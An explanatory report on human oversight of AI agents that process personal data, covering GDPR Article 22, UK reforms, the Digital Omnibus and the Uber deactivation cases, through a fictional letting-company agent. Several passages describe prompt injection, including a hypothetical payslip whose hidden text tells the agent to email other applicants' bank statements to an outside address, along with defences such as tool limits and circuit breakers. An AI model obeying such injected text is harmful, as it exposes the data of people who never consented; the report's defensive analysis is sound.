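# Human oversight of AI agents that handle personal data: design options and limits

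## AI agents, personal data and the points where a person can step in

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools, with little or no instruction between steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent can read a mailbox, search a database, fill in a form and make a payment before anyone looks at what it has done. Much of the information it handles is personal data, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, 2016) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A passing remark about someone in another person's email therefore counts as much as a bank statement. The EU's member states want to keep this definition in the current reform of the GDPR, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October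 2026).

Human oversight covers every arrangement that lets people supervise an automated system and change what it does. A clerk handles personal data slowly enough for a colleague to look over the file, but an agent may take thousands of steps a day across systems that belong to several organisations.

A fictional letting company in the EU uses an agent to screen rental applications. The figures in this example are illustrative. The agent handles 200 applications a day and makes 12 tool calls for each. A tool call is a single request to another system, such as a database query, an email or a payment. Nine of the calls stay inside the company's own systems. The other three have outside effects: the agent orders a credit report on the applicant, writes an assessment to a database that the company shares with other agencies, and sends the applicant the answer. The agent therefore makes 2,400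 tool calls a day, 600 of them with outside effects. Five per cent of its recommendations are wrong, which affects ten applicants a day.

### From the goal to the next step

An agent starts with a goal, which the user (the person who gives the agent its task) usually states in ordinary language. The wording can affect what personal data the agent looks for. "Find out whether this applicant is reliable" may prompt broader searches than "check whether this applicant's income covers the rent". According to the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, an agent's behaviour also depends on the team that designed and tuned it and on the team that deployed and configured it.

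The language model then breaks the goal into subtasks. In the AEPD's view, it does this by drawing on patterns of task decomposition in its training data, not by reasoning. The model can mix patterns that do not belong together, and the guidance gives the example of administrative procedures from different jurisdictions. The letting company's plan could therefore include a background check that is routine in another country but that nobody at the company meant to run.

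Next, the agent calls a tool. Even a call that only looks something up can disclose personal data, because the agent sends a name or a date of birth to whoever runs the other system. The credit bureau learns from the order for a credit report that this person is looking for a flat. The AEPD treats such calls as partial outputs that the agent sends to the outside world in the middle of a task and that the user may never see.

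The results an agent receives also contain data, often more than the task needs. A query for one tenancy record may return data on the whole household. A mailbox or a folder of meeting minutes holds details of people unconnected to the task. Results can also contain text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding a command in a document or web page in the hope that an agent will read and follow it.

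Some of this data is kept in agent memory, the information an agent stores and reuses in later steps or tasks. Short-term memory lasts for one run, while long-term memory persists between runs. The AEPD divides long-term memory by content into facts (such as a running profile of a user), past episodes that serve as examples, and rules for doing the task. Any of these can contain personal data. For instance, the letting company's agent might save last month's rejection of a named applicant as an example, then process that person's data again every time it writes a rejection. Logs let the company reconstruct what the agent did, which most forms of oversight need, but they also store personal data. Where one language model serves several tasks, its logs contain personal data from all of them.

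Once the agent has the result and has stored something in memory, it picks its next step and the loop starts again. An error in one step can carry over into later ones. The AEPD describes a badly written query that returns incomplete data, which the agent takes to be complete, draws false conclusions from and acts on. Suppose each of the 12 steps goes right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and any one of them spoils the outcome. Then 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent, of applications come out right. To reach the 95 per cent in the example, every step would have to succeed about 99.6 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, which may make the work harder for a person to check, because once the agent has matched an applicant to the wrong record, all the later steps are consistent with one another.

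Many systems split the work among several agents, each with its own tools and permissions. For example, one agent may plan while others carry out parts of the plan. Every hand-over passes personal data along, sometimes through a memory that all the agents share. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Data protection and privacy risks* of "cascading hallucinations", in which an agent generates something false but plausible about a person and passes it on through databases or to other agents. The letting company's shared database can spread errors in this way. If one agent records "income not verified" and the next reads it as "no income", the mistake can reach agencies that the applicant has not yet approached.

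### Who answers for the data, and whose data they are

An agent has no legal standing of its own. The ICO stresses that organisations, not their software, remain responsible for how they use personal information. Under the GDPR, that responsibility falls first on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor is an organisation that processes the data on the controller's behalf.

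The AEPD recommends working out who is a controller and who is a processor by imagining the same job done without AI. Its example is an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and fares, and books. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do this with the same data, and the same questions about purpose and necessity would arise. By that method, the letting company is a controller. The supplier that hosts the agent is its processor, as long as it handles applicants' data only for the company. The credit bureau is probably a separate controller, because it keeps its files for its own purposes. It is harder to determine how the duties divide when several organisations take part.

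Two other roles matter besides the user's. The reviewer is the person assigned to check, change or stop what the agent does. The affected person is the one whose data the agent processes or about whom someone makes a decision; the GDPR's term is "data subject". At the letting company, the user is a member of staff, and the reviewer is either a colleague or the same person. The affected person is the applicant, who has no access to the agent and may not know it exists. The file will also contain data about a former landlord, an employer who gave a reference and perhaps a partner.

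This gap between user and affected person is easy to overlook because so many controls in agent products work by asking the user. Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised it in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December. When someone connects an agent to a private mailbox, the agent can also read what other people wrote to that mailbox, and the regulator says those people are "likely to have no knowledge" of it. The mailbox owner can click "allow", but the correspondents have not given permission.

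Three principles of data protection law bear most directly on what an agent may do with personal data. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for a specific, stated purpose and not use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation requires it to process only the data it needs for that purpose. Accuracy requires it to keep the data correct and fix errors promptly.

Agents make all three principles harder to follow, and how much harder depends on their design. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The agent could download the list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one name. The ICO sees a risk that organisations will describe an agent's purpose so broadly that any operation fits. The organisations and experts it consulted disagreed about minimisation. Some wanted a person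 to choose in advance what data an agent can access, and perhaps to allow more once the system has proved reliable. Others preferred wider access from the start, because context makes agents perform better and give more personal results. The ICO's position is that access needs a justification, and that "might be useful in the future" is not one. So the letting company cannot give its agent access to ten years of tenancy files merely because they might improve its predictions. On accuracy, a false entry in an agent's memory can affect many decisions, while a clerk's mistake might affect only one.

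### Five points of intervention

The controller chooses how much an agent does alone. The AEPD sets out four levels: the agent proposes and a person acts; the two work together; the agent acts but consults a person or waits for approval; the agent acts and a person observes. The choice matters legally because the special rules of Article 22 of the GDPR apply when nobody takes a meaningful part in a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The ICO's Tech Futures report on agentic AI also found that a system's design affects how data protection law applies to it, and it includes systems with no means to monitor or stop the agent's actions among its examples of poor design.

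A person can step in at five points. The first is before the agent starts, when the controller limits which tools it can call, which records it can open and how long its memory lasts. The AEPD suggests a whitelist of approved services for each kind of task, rigid formats for the values an agent passes to a tool, and separate memory for separate cases. In the letting company, the credit-report tool could accept only an application number, so that the agent cannot order a report on the applicant's sister. Limits like these apply to all 2,400 calls a day without anyone having to watch the agent while it runs.

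One such limit is the "Rule of 2", which security engineers first drew up for web browsers and later adapted to agents. It allows an agent to have at most two of three properties without further safeguards: it processes input that nobody controls, it has access to sensitive information, and it acts automatically. The letting company's agent has all three because it reads documents that strangers upload, sees their finances, and sends things out automatically. On the AEPD's reading, nobody should permit this combination, and since the company can hardly do without the documents or the financial data, a person has to supervise the agent's actions. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security only, so an agent could satisfy it and still judge people on outdated records.

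The second point is approval before an action, where the agent must stop at a checkpoint and wait for a person's consent. The ICO mentions agents that buy things freely up to a set amount and ask permission above it, and others that ask before they open certain personal information. The letting company could place a checkpoint before any of its three outside effects, or before all of them, which would mean 600 requests a day.

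During the task, a person can watch the agent and stop it if necessary. Many current agents offer a live view of the browser or a running description of what they are doing. Part of the monitoring can be automated with a circuit breaker, a programmed rule that halts an agent when a set condition occurs, such as an endless loop or sudden access to a large number of records. The ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and thinks they may have to rely on other agents to do it, which would themselves need oversight.

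Reversal takes place after the agent has acted. The company restores a record that the agent overwrote or deletes an entry that the agent should never have made. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read. The company can then only take a compensating action, a later step that offsets the earlier one, such as sending a corrected letter.

At the fifth point, the affected person can ask for a human to review the case. UK law, as the ICO summarises it, requires organisations to tell people about important automated decisions and gives those people the right to contest them and ask for human intervention. This is the only one of the five points where someone outside the organisation initiates the review. Applicants can also provide facts about their own lives that are not in the company's files.

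Relying on only one of these, usually approval, for human oversight does not work, as two failures at the letting company show.

Suppose the credit bureau returns the report of another person with the same name. The limits don't prevent this error, because the agent was allowed to order a report and did so in the right form. A reviewer at a checkpoint might catch the mistake if the approval screen shows the date of birth on the report next to the one on the application. Monitoring will probably miss it, because one bad match among 200 applications looks like ordinary traffic. If the error comes to light a month later, the company can delete its entry in the shared database, but other agencies may already have acted on it. The applicant would see at once that the debts belong to someone else, but only if the rejection gives its grounds, and by then the flat may already be let.

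Suppose that an uploaded payslip contains hidden text telling the agent to send the bank statements of all current applicants to an outside address. The most useful safeguard here is a technical limit that lets the email tool write only to the address on the application being processed. Failing that, a circuit breaker could halt the agent once it starts opening files unrelated to that application. Reversal achieves little after the statements have been sent. The other applicants' right to ask for a human review would not help them, since none would have received a decision to contest.

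## When an agent's action counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts serious decisions taken without meaningful human involvement, but much of what an agent does with personal data falls outside it. Article 22 probably applies when the letting company's agent turns down an applicant, but probably not when the agent sends 200 people's bank statements to a stranger, which may do far more harm. A controller that plans human oversight around Article 22 alone will miss some of the most damaging things an agent can do.

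### The test in Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by automated means alone if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article expressly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability or health. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour on automated processing alone. The EU made this a general right in 1995 and carried it over into the GDPR.

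To count as an automated decision, an agent's action must first be a decision, a term the GDPR does not define. Most of the agent's 12 tool calls per applicant only fetch or move information. The final answer is clearly a decision, so the letting company has at least 200 decisions a day to account for. An earlier step can also count if later steps depend heavily on it.

The decision must also be solely automated. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement has to be meaningful rather than token. If a clerk confirms every refusal without looking at the files, the refusals still fall within Article 22. A decision falls outside it only if a reviewer can change the decision before it takes effect.

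Finally, the decision must have a legal or "similarly significant" effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example when an authority refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significant" is vaguer. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. It doesn't mention housing in these examples, but being refused a tenancy affects someone's life at least as much as being refused a credit card.

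The authorities' guidelines treat Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions. On that reading, the letting company needs a legal ground before its agent refuses the first applicant. If Article 22 were read only as a right to object, the agent could refuse people until somebody complained, and applicants who do not know that an agent is involved would rarely complain.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated significant decision if:

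- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

None of the exceptions fits the letting company well. No statute requires it to let an agent choose tenants. Consent has to be free, and applicants who need a home have little choice if the agent is the only way to apply. The company could solve this by offering to have a clerk decide instead, on equal terms. The contract exception is the most promising, but it applies only if using the agent is necessary for the contract. The company can argue that nobody could read 200 applications a day in time. An applicant can reply that letting companies managed without AI for decades, and that hiring another clerk is expensive but possible.

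A controller that relies on contract or consent must also provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. Whichever exception applies, the controller must tell people that it is using automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

The limits are tighter for special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. Article 22(4) allows a solely automated significant decision to use such data only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. This is a problem for agents that read whole documents, because a German payslip can show church tax, and a bank statement can show union dues or payments to a clinic. The agent sees these details when it assesses the applicant, even though the company never asked for them, and it is hard to prove afterwards that they played no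 part. It is safer to remove them before the language model receives the document.

### When a score is already the decision

Many automated systems produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and supplies the score to businesses. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it only supplied the score and that its customers made the decisions.

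The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument on 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection. The bureau would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not do so because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it. Rijo notes that the ruling brought credit bureaus within Article 22 alongside the lenders.

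The judgment matters for agents because they often work in chains. Suppose the letting company splits its agent in two. One agent gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, and the other sends a refusal to everyone below 40. The company is the controller of both, and no person takes part at any stage. This is a solely automated decision however many agents share the work. The AEPD likewise treats an agent as a means of carrying out processing, and that processing may also include other systems and work done by people. Whether a decision is solely automated therefore depends on the whole process from application to answer.

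Now suppose that a clerk replaces the second agent, sees the score and decides. Whether the clerk draws strongly on the score is a question of fact, and the Court set no percentage. The rate of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In the running example, 5 per cent of the agent's 200 daily recommendations are wrong, so a clerk who caught every error would still agree with 190, only ten fewer than a clerk who never opened a file. It is more informative to check what happens to applicants with low scores, and whether the clerk ever accepts one for a reason the score did not take into account.

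The most difficult chains cross between organisations. The letting company's agent writes an assessment of each applicant to a database that other agencies use. If one of those agencies' agents refuses everyone marked "unreliable", the letting company may have taken an automated decision about a person it never refused itself. By the logic of SCHUFA, it would need its own exception under Article 22 for the entry, and the contract exception is a poor fit because the contract in question is with someone else.

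The company's legal position then depends on how others use its output, which it may not know. It could require the other agencies to explain how they use the entries, or treat every entry as a decision from the start. It could also share only facts, such as whether a tenancy ended with unpaid rent, instead of assessments. That would reduce the risk, but other agencies could still refuse people automatically because of a single fact. The SCHUFA case concerned only a calculated probability, but the Court's reasoning seems to apply equally to a language model's written assessment, which can influence the recipient just as much.

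### The UK permits most of these decisions

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, enacted in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, replaced Article 22. The test is almost the same as the EU's. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Unlike in the EU, however, a UK controller can take such decisions without finding an exception, provided that it has an ordinary lawful basis for the processing and puts the required safeguards in place. A British letting company, for example, would not have to show that its agent's decisions were necessary for the tenancy.

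One of the two restrictions in Article 22B applies to decisions based even "partly" on special category data, so the union dues on a bank statement are a problem in Britain too. The controller can obtain explicit consent to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest.

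The second restriction is that an organisation cannot rely on what UK law calls a recognised legitimate interest as its lawful basis for solely automated significant decisions. A recognised legitimate interest is a purpose that Parliament has approved in advance as in the public interest, such as preventing crime, and an organisation that relies on one does not have to weigh the impact on the people concerned. A bank that lets an agent freeze accounts on suspicion of fraud therefore needs a different lawful basis.

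The government can also change the UK definitions without a new Act. Article 22D lets it specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. Other parts of the same Act set different tests. For the police and other law enforcement bodies, only adverse effects count. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An override button that nobody presses might satisfy that test, but would not count as meaningful involvement under the rules for a letting company.

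Neither law defines "decision". The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, updated on 31 March 2026, defines it as a conclusion or outcome that follows some consideration or analysis and that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. A system that merely applies a rule a person has already set does not make a decision. In the ICO's example, a shop decides which payment cards it takes, and its system only carries out that decision by accepting or rejecting cards. By contrast, a lettings platform that weighs someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour makes a judgement about that person, even if no human ever formulates it.

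The ICO suggests judging significance by the effect on a person's finances, work, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. A decision can be trivial for some people and serious for others. The ICO says an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell the two groups apart. The ICO's *What is ADM?*, from the same set of drafts, notes that using AI to summarise a meeting will usually have no significant effect.

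### Five hard cases

The ICO's drafts do not bind courts in the EU, but their definition of a decision is precise enough to apply to real agent actions. The ICO warns organisations to consider the elements of the test together, because if they misidentify the decision, they are likely to look for human involvement in the wrong place. For instance, a clerk who approves the wording of every rejection letter has no part in choosing who receives one.

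An agent's ranking can be a solely automated decision for some applicants and only an aid to human judgement for others. For example, forty people apply for one flat, the agent ranks them, and a clerk reads the top ten files and picks a tenant. The clerk may use plenty of judgement in choosing among those ten, but the ranking alone excludes the other thirty. It is based on an evaluation of their personal data, it affects their access to housing, and nobody can change it before it takes effect. If the clerk read all forty files and used the ranking only to decide where to begin, it would not be a solely automated decision for any of the applicants.

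If an agent never opens an application, whether that counts as a decision depends mainly on the reason. If the agent reads the first line of an email, concludes that the sender is a poor prospect and moves on, it has made an evaluation with a consequence. That probably counts as a decision, even though the agent wrote nothing down. If a manager has told the agent to ignore anything that arrives after Friday noon, then on the ICO's reasoning the manager made the decision, as in the payment card example. If the agent reaches its step limit with 15 emails unread, nobody has assessed those applicants, so it is hard to say that anyone has reached a conclusion about them.

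All these people lose the flat in the same way, and none of them can tell from outside which rule applies. The company may not know either unless its logs record why the agent skipped a file. One could argue for a broader reading, because an organisation that sets a step limit knows that some people's emails will go unread and leaves the agent to determine whose. That argument is strong if the agent opens the emails in order of how promising they look, because the limit then works as a cut-off in a ranking, but weak if it opens them in order of arrival.

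The ICO says that automatically freezing an account because of suspected fraud can be a significant decision, since it affects the person's finances and may have further consequences. Even if the freeze is temporary, the customer may miss a rent payment before an employee reviews it the next morning. That review can serve as a safeguard, but it does not turn the original freeze into a human decision, because the freeze has already taken effect. Locking an account after three wrong passwords looks similar to the customer but is legally different, because the system applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone.

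An agent might confuse two applicants with similar names and email one of them the other's bank statements. The mistake could lead to identity theft, or even to a death if the file contains the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner. It still isn't an automated decision, because the agent reached no conclusion about the person whose data it disclosed. The agent decided where to send the email in the everyday sense, but it did not evaluate that person. Broadening the definition to include such mistakes would achieve little, because contesting a decision cannot undo the disclosure.

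**Deleting a record.** An agent tidying a database mistakes two tenants' records for duplicates and deletes one, along with six years of punctual payments. This too looks like a data-handling error rather than a decision about the tenant. It is different if the agent removes people from a housing waiting list because it infers that they are no longer interested. The agent has then drawn a conclusion about each person, and they lose their chance of a home. If the tenant whose record was deleted later applies for another flat and is refused because a scoring agent finds no payment history, Article 22 covers the refusal but not the deletion that caused it.

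An agent's most harmful errors can fall outside Article 22 because they involve no judgement about anyone. The article was written when the typical automated system calculated a score or checked eligibility, and could not also send emails or delete files.

### The duties that apply to everything else

The AEPD's guidance on agents reflects this in its chapter on automated decisions, which covers "other automated actions" separately from Article 22. An action outside Article 22 still involves processing personal data, so the rest of the GDPR applies. Besides the general principles, three duties are especially relevant.

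The GDPR requires security measures that match the risk, and these must cover accidental loss and disclosure as well as attacks. The misdirected email and the mistaken deletion both legally count as personal data breaches, even though no outsider broke in. The controller must normally report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the controller must also tell the people affected, which may be how the applicant whose bank statements were sent to the wrong person first learns that an agent was involved.

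The controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This is a written analysis of what could go wrong and what the controller will do about it. An assessment that lists only the agent's decisions would include the letting company's 200 answers a day but leave out most of what the agent's tools can do. It would be better to ask, for each tool, what happens if the agent calls it with the wrong name, file or recipient. The assessment would then list the database tool twice, because other agencies rely on what the agent writes and because the agent might overwrite or delete something.

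Data protection by design, the third duty, requires the controller to build the data protection principles into the system. For the letting company, this could mean restricting where the email tool can send messages, or giving the agent a database account that cannot delete anything. The AEPD also lists compulsory human supervision as a measure for tools that could have a greater impact. This rule depends on what the tool can do, so it works even if lawyers disagree about whether a particular action is a decision.

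These duties are more flexible than Article 22 because none of them expressly requires human review. A controller can meet them with technical limits alone if those are adequate, and such limits are probably better than a tired reviewer at preventing misdirected emails. But someone whose record the agent deleted cannot use Article 22 to insist that a human reconsider the deletion, though they can still ask for access to their data, demand a correction or complain to the authority.

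### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising these rules. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the first draft from the member states' side, reproduces the Commission's wording for Article 22. That wording replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. The Commission said this would increase legal certainty.

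The larger change would let a controller rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". That would settle the letting company's dispute in its favour, because it would no longer matter that a clerk could do the job. The company would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the tenancy, which is easy if it has forty applicants and one flat. Under the accompanying recital, controllers should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but the comparison does not include using a clerk.

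The Council's first draft, from February, apparently dropped the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the removal. EDRi's March commentary, *The Digital Omnibus*, called the article one of the GDPR's "key safeguards" against harmful automated decisions.

Two months later, an amendment returned in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May. The draft restored the words "right not to be subject to a decision", but its recital appears to keep the most important part of the Commission's idea, that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If this version had become law, the EU would have formally kept its prohibition but moved closer to the UK in practice, at least for decisions about contracts. It would have made little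 difference to entries in a shared database, because they are not necessary for any contract between the applicant and the company that writes them.

The May draft also affected actions outside Article 22. It extended data protection by design to processors, which would help because the supplier that hosts an agent often determines whether a customer can restrict the agent's tools at all. But it kept the Commission's plan to require controllers to notify the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk. Many misdirected emails would then go unreported, and regulators would learn less about how often agents make such mistakes.

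*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October 2026 and adopted a negotiating mandate two weeks later. White's summary of the mandate covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The May draft shows where the negotiations stood in spring, and its wording may not be the Council's final position.

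The European Parliament had no position in October, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report by the German news site netzpolitik.org, puts Parliament's decision in February 2027 and notes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's mandate. The two institutions can begin negotiating only after Parliament has decided. Until they agree and a new law takes effect, a controller in the EU that wants its agent to decide alone needs one of the current exceptions in Article 22.

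## What makes human involvement meaningful

A controller without one of these exceptions can involve a person in the decisions. The letting company could have a clerk confirm or change the agent's 200 daily recommendations. Whether this takes the decisions outside Article 22 depends on what the clerk does with the recommendations.

### Before the decision or after it

Meaningful human involvement comes before a decision takes effect, unlike human intervention that the affected person requests afterwards. The ICO gives the example of a bank that uses profiling to set credit card limits in real time and looks at an individual case only if the customer challenges the result. The challenge is a safeguard for the customer, but the original decision was still solely automated.

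The ICO doesn't count designing or building a system as involvement either, because this work happens too long before any real decision to change a particular outcome. Someone who only enters the data isn't involved either. By that reasoning, the manager who configures the letting company's agent and the auditor who studies last quarter's refusals take no part in today's refusals, although either may do more for applicants than the clerk does. Design does count when it sets a fixed rule that leaves the system nothing to evaluate, as with the shop's payment cards.

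The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, uses "intervention" for review before a decision, while Article 22 uses it for the safeguard afterwards, so the two are easy to confuse. The authority notes that much of its advice is relevant to both.

### From "token gesture" to detailed criteria

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board replaced in 2018, ruled out a "token gesture" as human involvement in its 2017 guidelines. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* quotes the key passage, under which a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

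The ICO's draft guidance turns the standard into five criteria. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence that outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision,
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

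The ICO does not regard this list as complete, and it also wants organisations to record how the person took part.

The last criterion is especially hard to meet when the system is an agent. The agent's summary of an application can read just as fluently when it is based on the wrong person's credit report, so the clerk also needs the original documents. Giving the clerk the full log of all 12 tool calls might not help, since the Dutch authority warns that a reviewer can be overwhelmed by too much data as easily as misled by too little.

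The AEPD also considers whether the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, suitable training, independence, diligence and the means to do the job, such as information, tools and time. For example, a prison officer who carries out a parole decision cannot change the algorithm's prediction of reoffending that influenced it. The AEPD warns that even a qualified reviewer with authority may be kept from using it independently, because an organisation that has invested in a system may discourage staff from questioning it or limit how many decisions they can dispute. It recommends continuous review of the process and, in some cases, more than one supervisor.

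The Dutch authority published the final version of its guidance on 23 July 2025. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads, genuine authority to override and continuous monitoring among the requirements.

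The March draft gives examples of reviewers who have authority formally but little in practice. In one, a manager receives an automated alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system. In another, from Poland, a handbook told employment service staff that the system recorded every change they made. They rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

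The draft also goes further than the ICO on what a reviewer should consider. The ICO refers to the data and factors on which the decision was based. The Dutch authority also wants reviewers to be able to consider facts the algorithm never had, and says that otherwise the decision may still count as solely automated. It gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. At the letting company, a clerk who only checks that the agent read the payslip correctly might satisfy the ICO's wording. Under the Dutch approach, the clerk could also consider that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. Data minimisation still limits what reviewers can ask for, and a request for more information can itself burden the applicant.

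### Timing and spot checks

Under the ICO's draft, the review must come before the organisation applies the decision to a person, while the reviewer can still change it. The letting company's clerk therefore has to review the file before the agent makes its entry in the shared database. If the clerk reviews it just before the answer goes out, other agencies may already have refused the applicant because of that entry.

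A decision may take effect before anyone can review it and step in, as in the AEPD's examples of people boarding a flight or entering a gym. The controller then has to either slow the process down or accept that the decision is solely automated and find a legal basis for it.

A system may still choose which cases people review, provided that its choice has no consequences until someone has reviewed the case. In its advice on automated selection in public administration, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that authorities can, without specific legislation, select people by risk for assessment with meaningful human intervention. Authorities must examine and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically.

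Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. If the clerk examines 20 of the day's 200 recommendations, the other 180 are solely automated. A random sample of 20 would contain, on average, only one of the ten wrong recommendations.

Others argue that light checks are enough for low-risk processing. The GDPR scales many duties to risk, including security and data protection by design. A footnote in the Dutch draft also gives this view a little support, stating that a decision with less far-reaching consequences may require less time. That would justify a shorter review, but it would not justify leaving some people out of the review.

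The two positions address different legal questions. The ICO's rule determines whether a particular significant decision was solely automated, so a careful review of one applicant's file does not count as human involvement in the decision about the next applicant. The risk-based view concerns how closely a controller must supervise its processing in general, including the many agent actions that are not significant decisions. The letting company could therefore spot-check how its agent files documents, but someone must review every refusal if the company wants to stay outside Article 22.

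With two hours to review 200 files, a clerk could spend six minutes on each of 20 files or 36 seconds on each of the 200. Neither option takes all 200 decisions outside the rules on solely automated decisions, because 36 seconds is too short for a meaningful review and, under the ICO's rule, a thorough review of a sample doesn't count as a review of the rest. The rule on samples may seem perverse, since the company would probably learn more about its agent's faults from the 20 careful reviews, and fixing those faults would help all later applicants. A British company could openly treat the decisions as solely automated and use the two hours for the sample, but one in the EU would first need an exception.

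### What Uber's reviewers did

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, Uber argued that its software only took the first step, applying dozens of rules to detect fraud, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber also said that internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków and, by Uber's account, investigated each case manually after a signal of possible fraud.

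On paper, this meets several of the regulators' criteria. For three of the drivers, however, the court found that Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decision, and it saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. The fourth driver had been interviewed before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible. Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, notes that the court overturned the first-instance decision on the reviewers' role.

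Uber lost because it could not show what its staff in Kraków had contributed, not because the court found that they had approved everything unread. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and decided on the basis of the conversation. A controller that relies on reviewers therefore needs records of what they looked at and why they agreed. An interview was good evidence in this case, but the judgment does not require one. The ICO's example of meaningful involvement is an HR manager who reviews attendance data before issuing a warning, and it does not mention an interview.

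The Ola judgment is less relevant to reviewers. According to WageIndicator's summary, the drivers wanted to see data such as their "fraud probability score" and earnings profile, and to know how Ola allocated journeys. Metikoš notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that in all three cases the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms.

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other deactivations, in which it found no human involvement. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority (CNIL), these included temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first (PPC Land, 2026).

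Uber is appealing the Dutch regulator's fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, a suspended driver loses income immediately, so a later review comes too late to prevent that loss, as with a frozen bank account.

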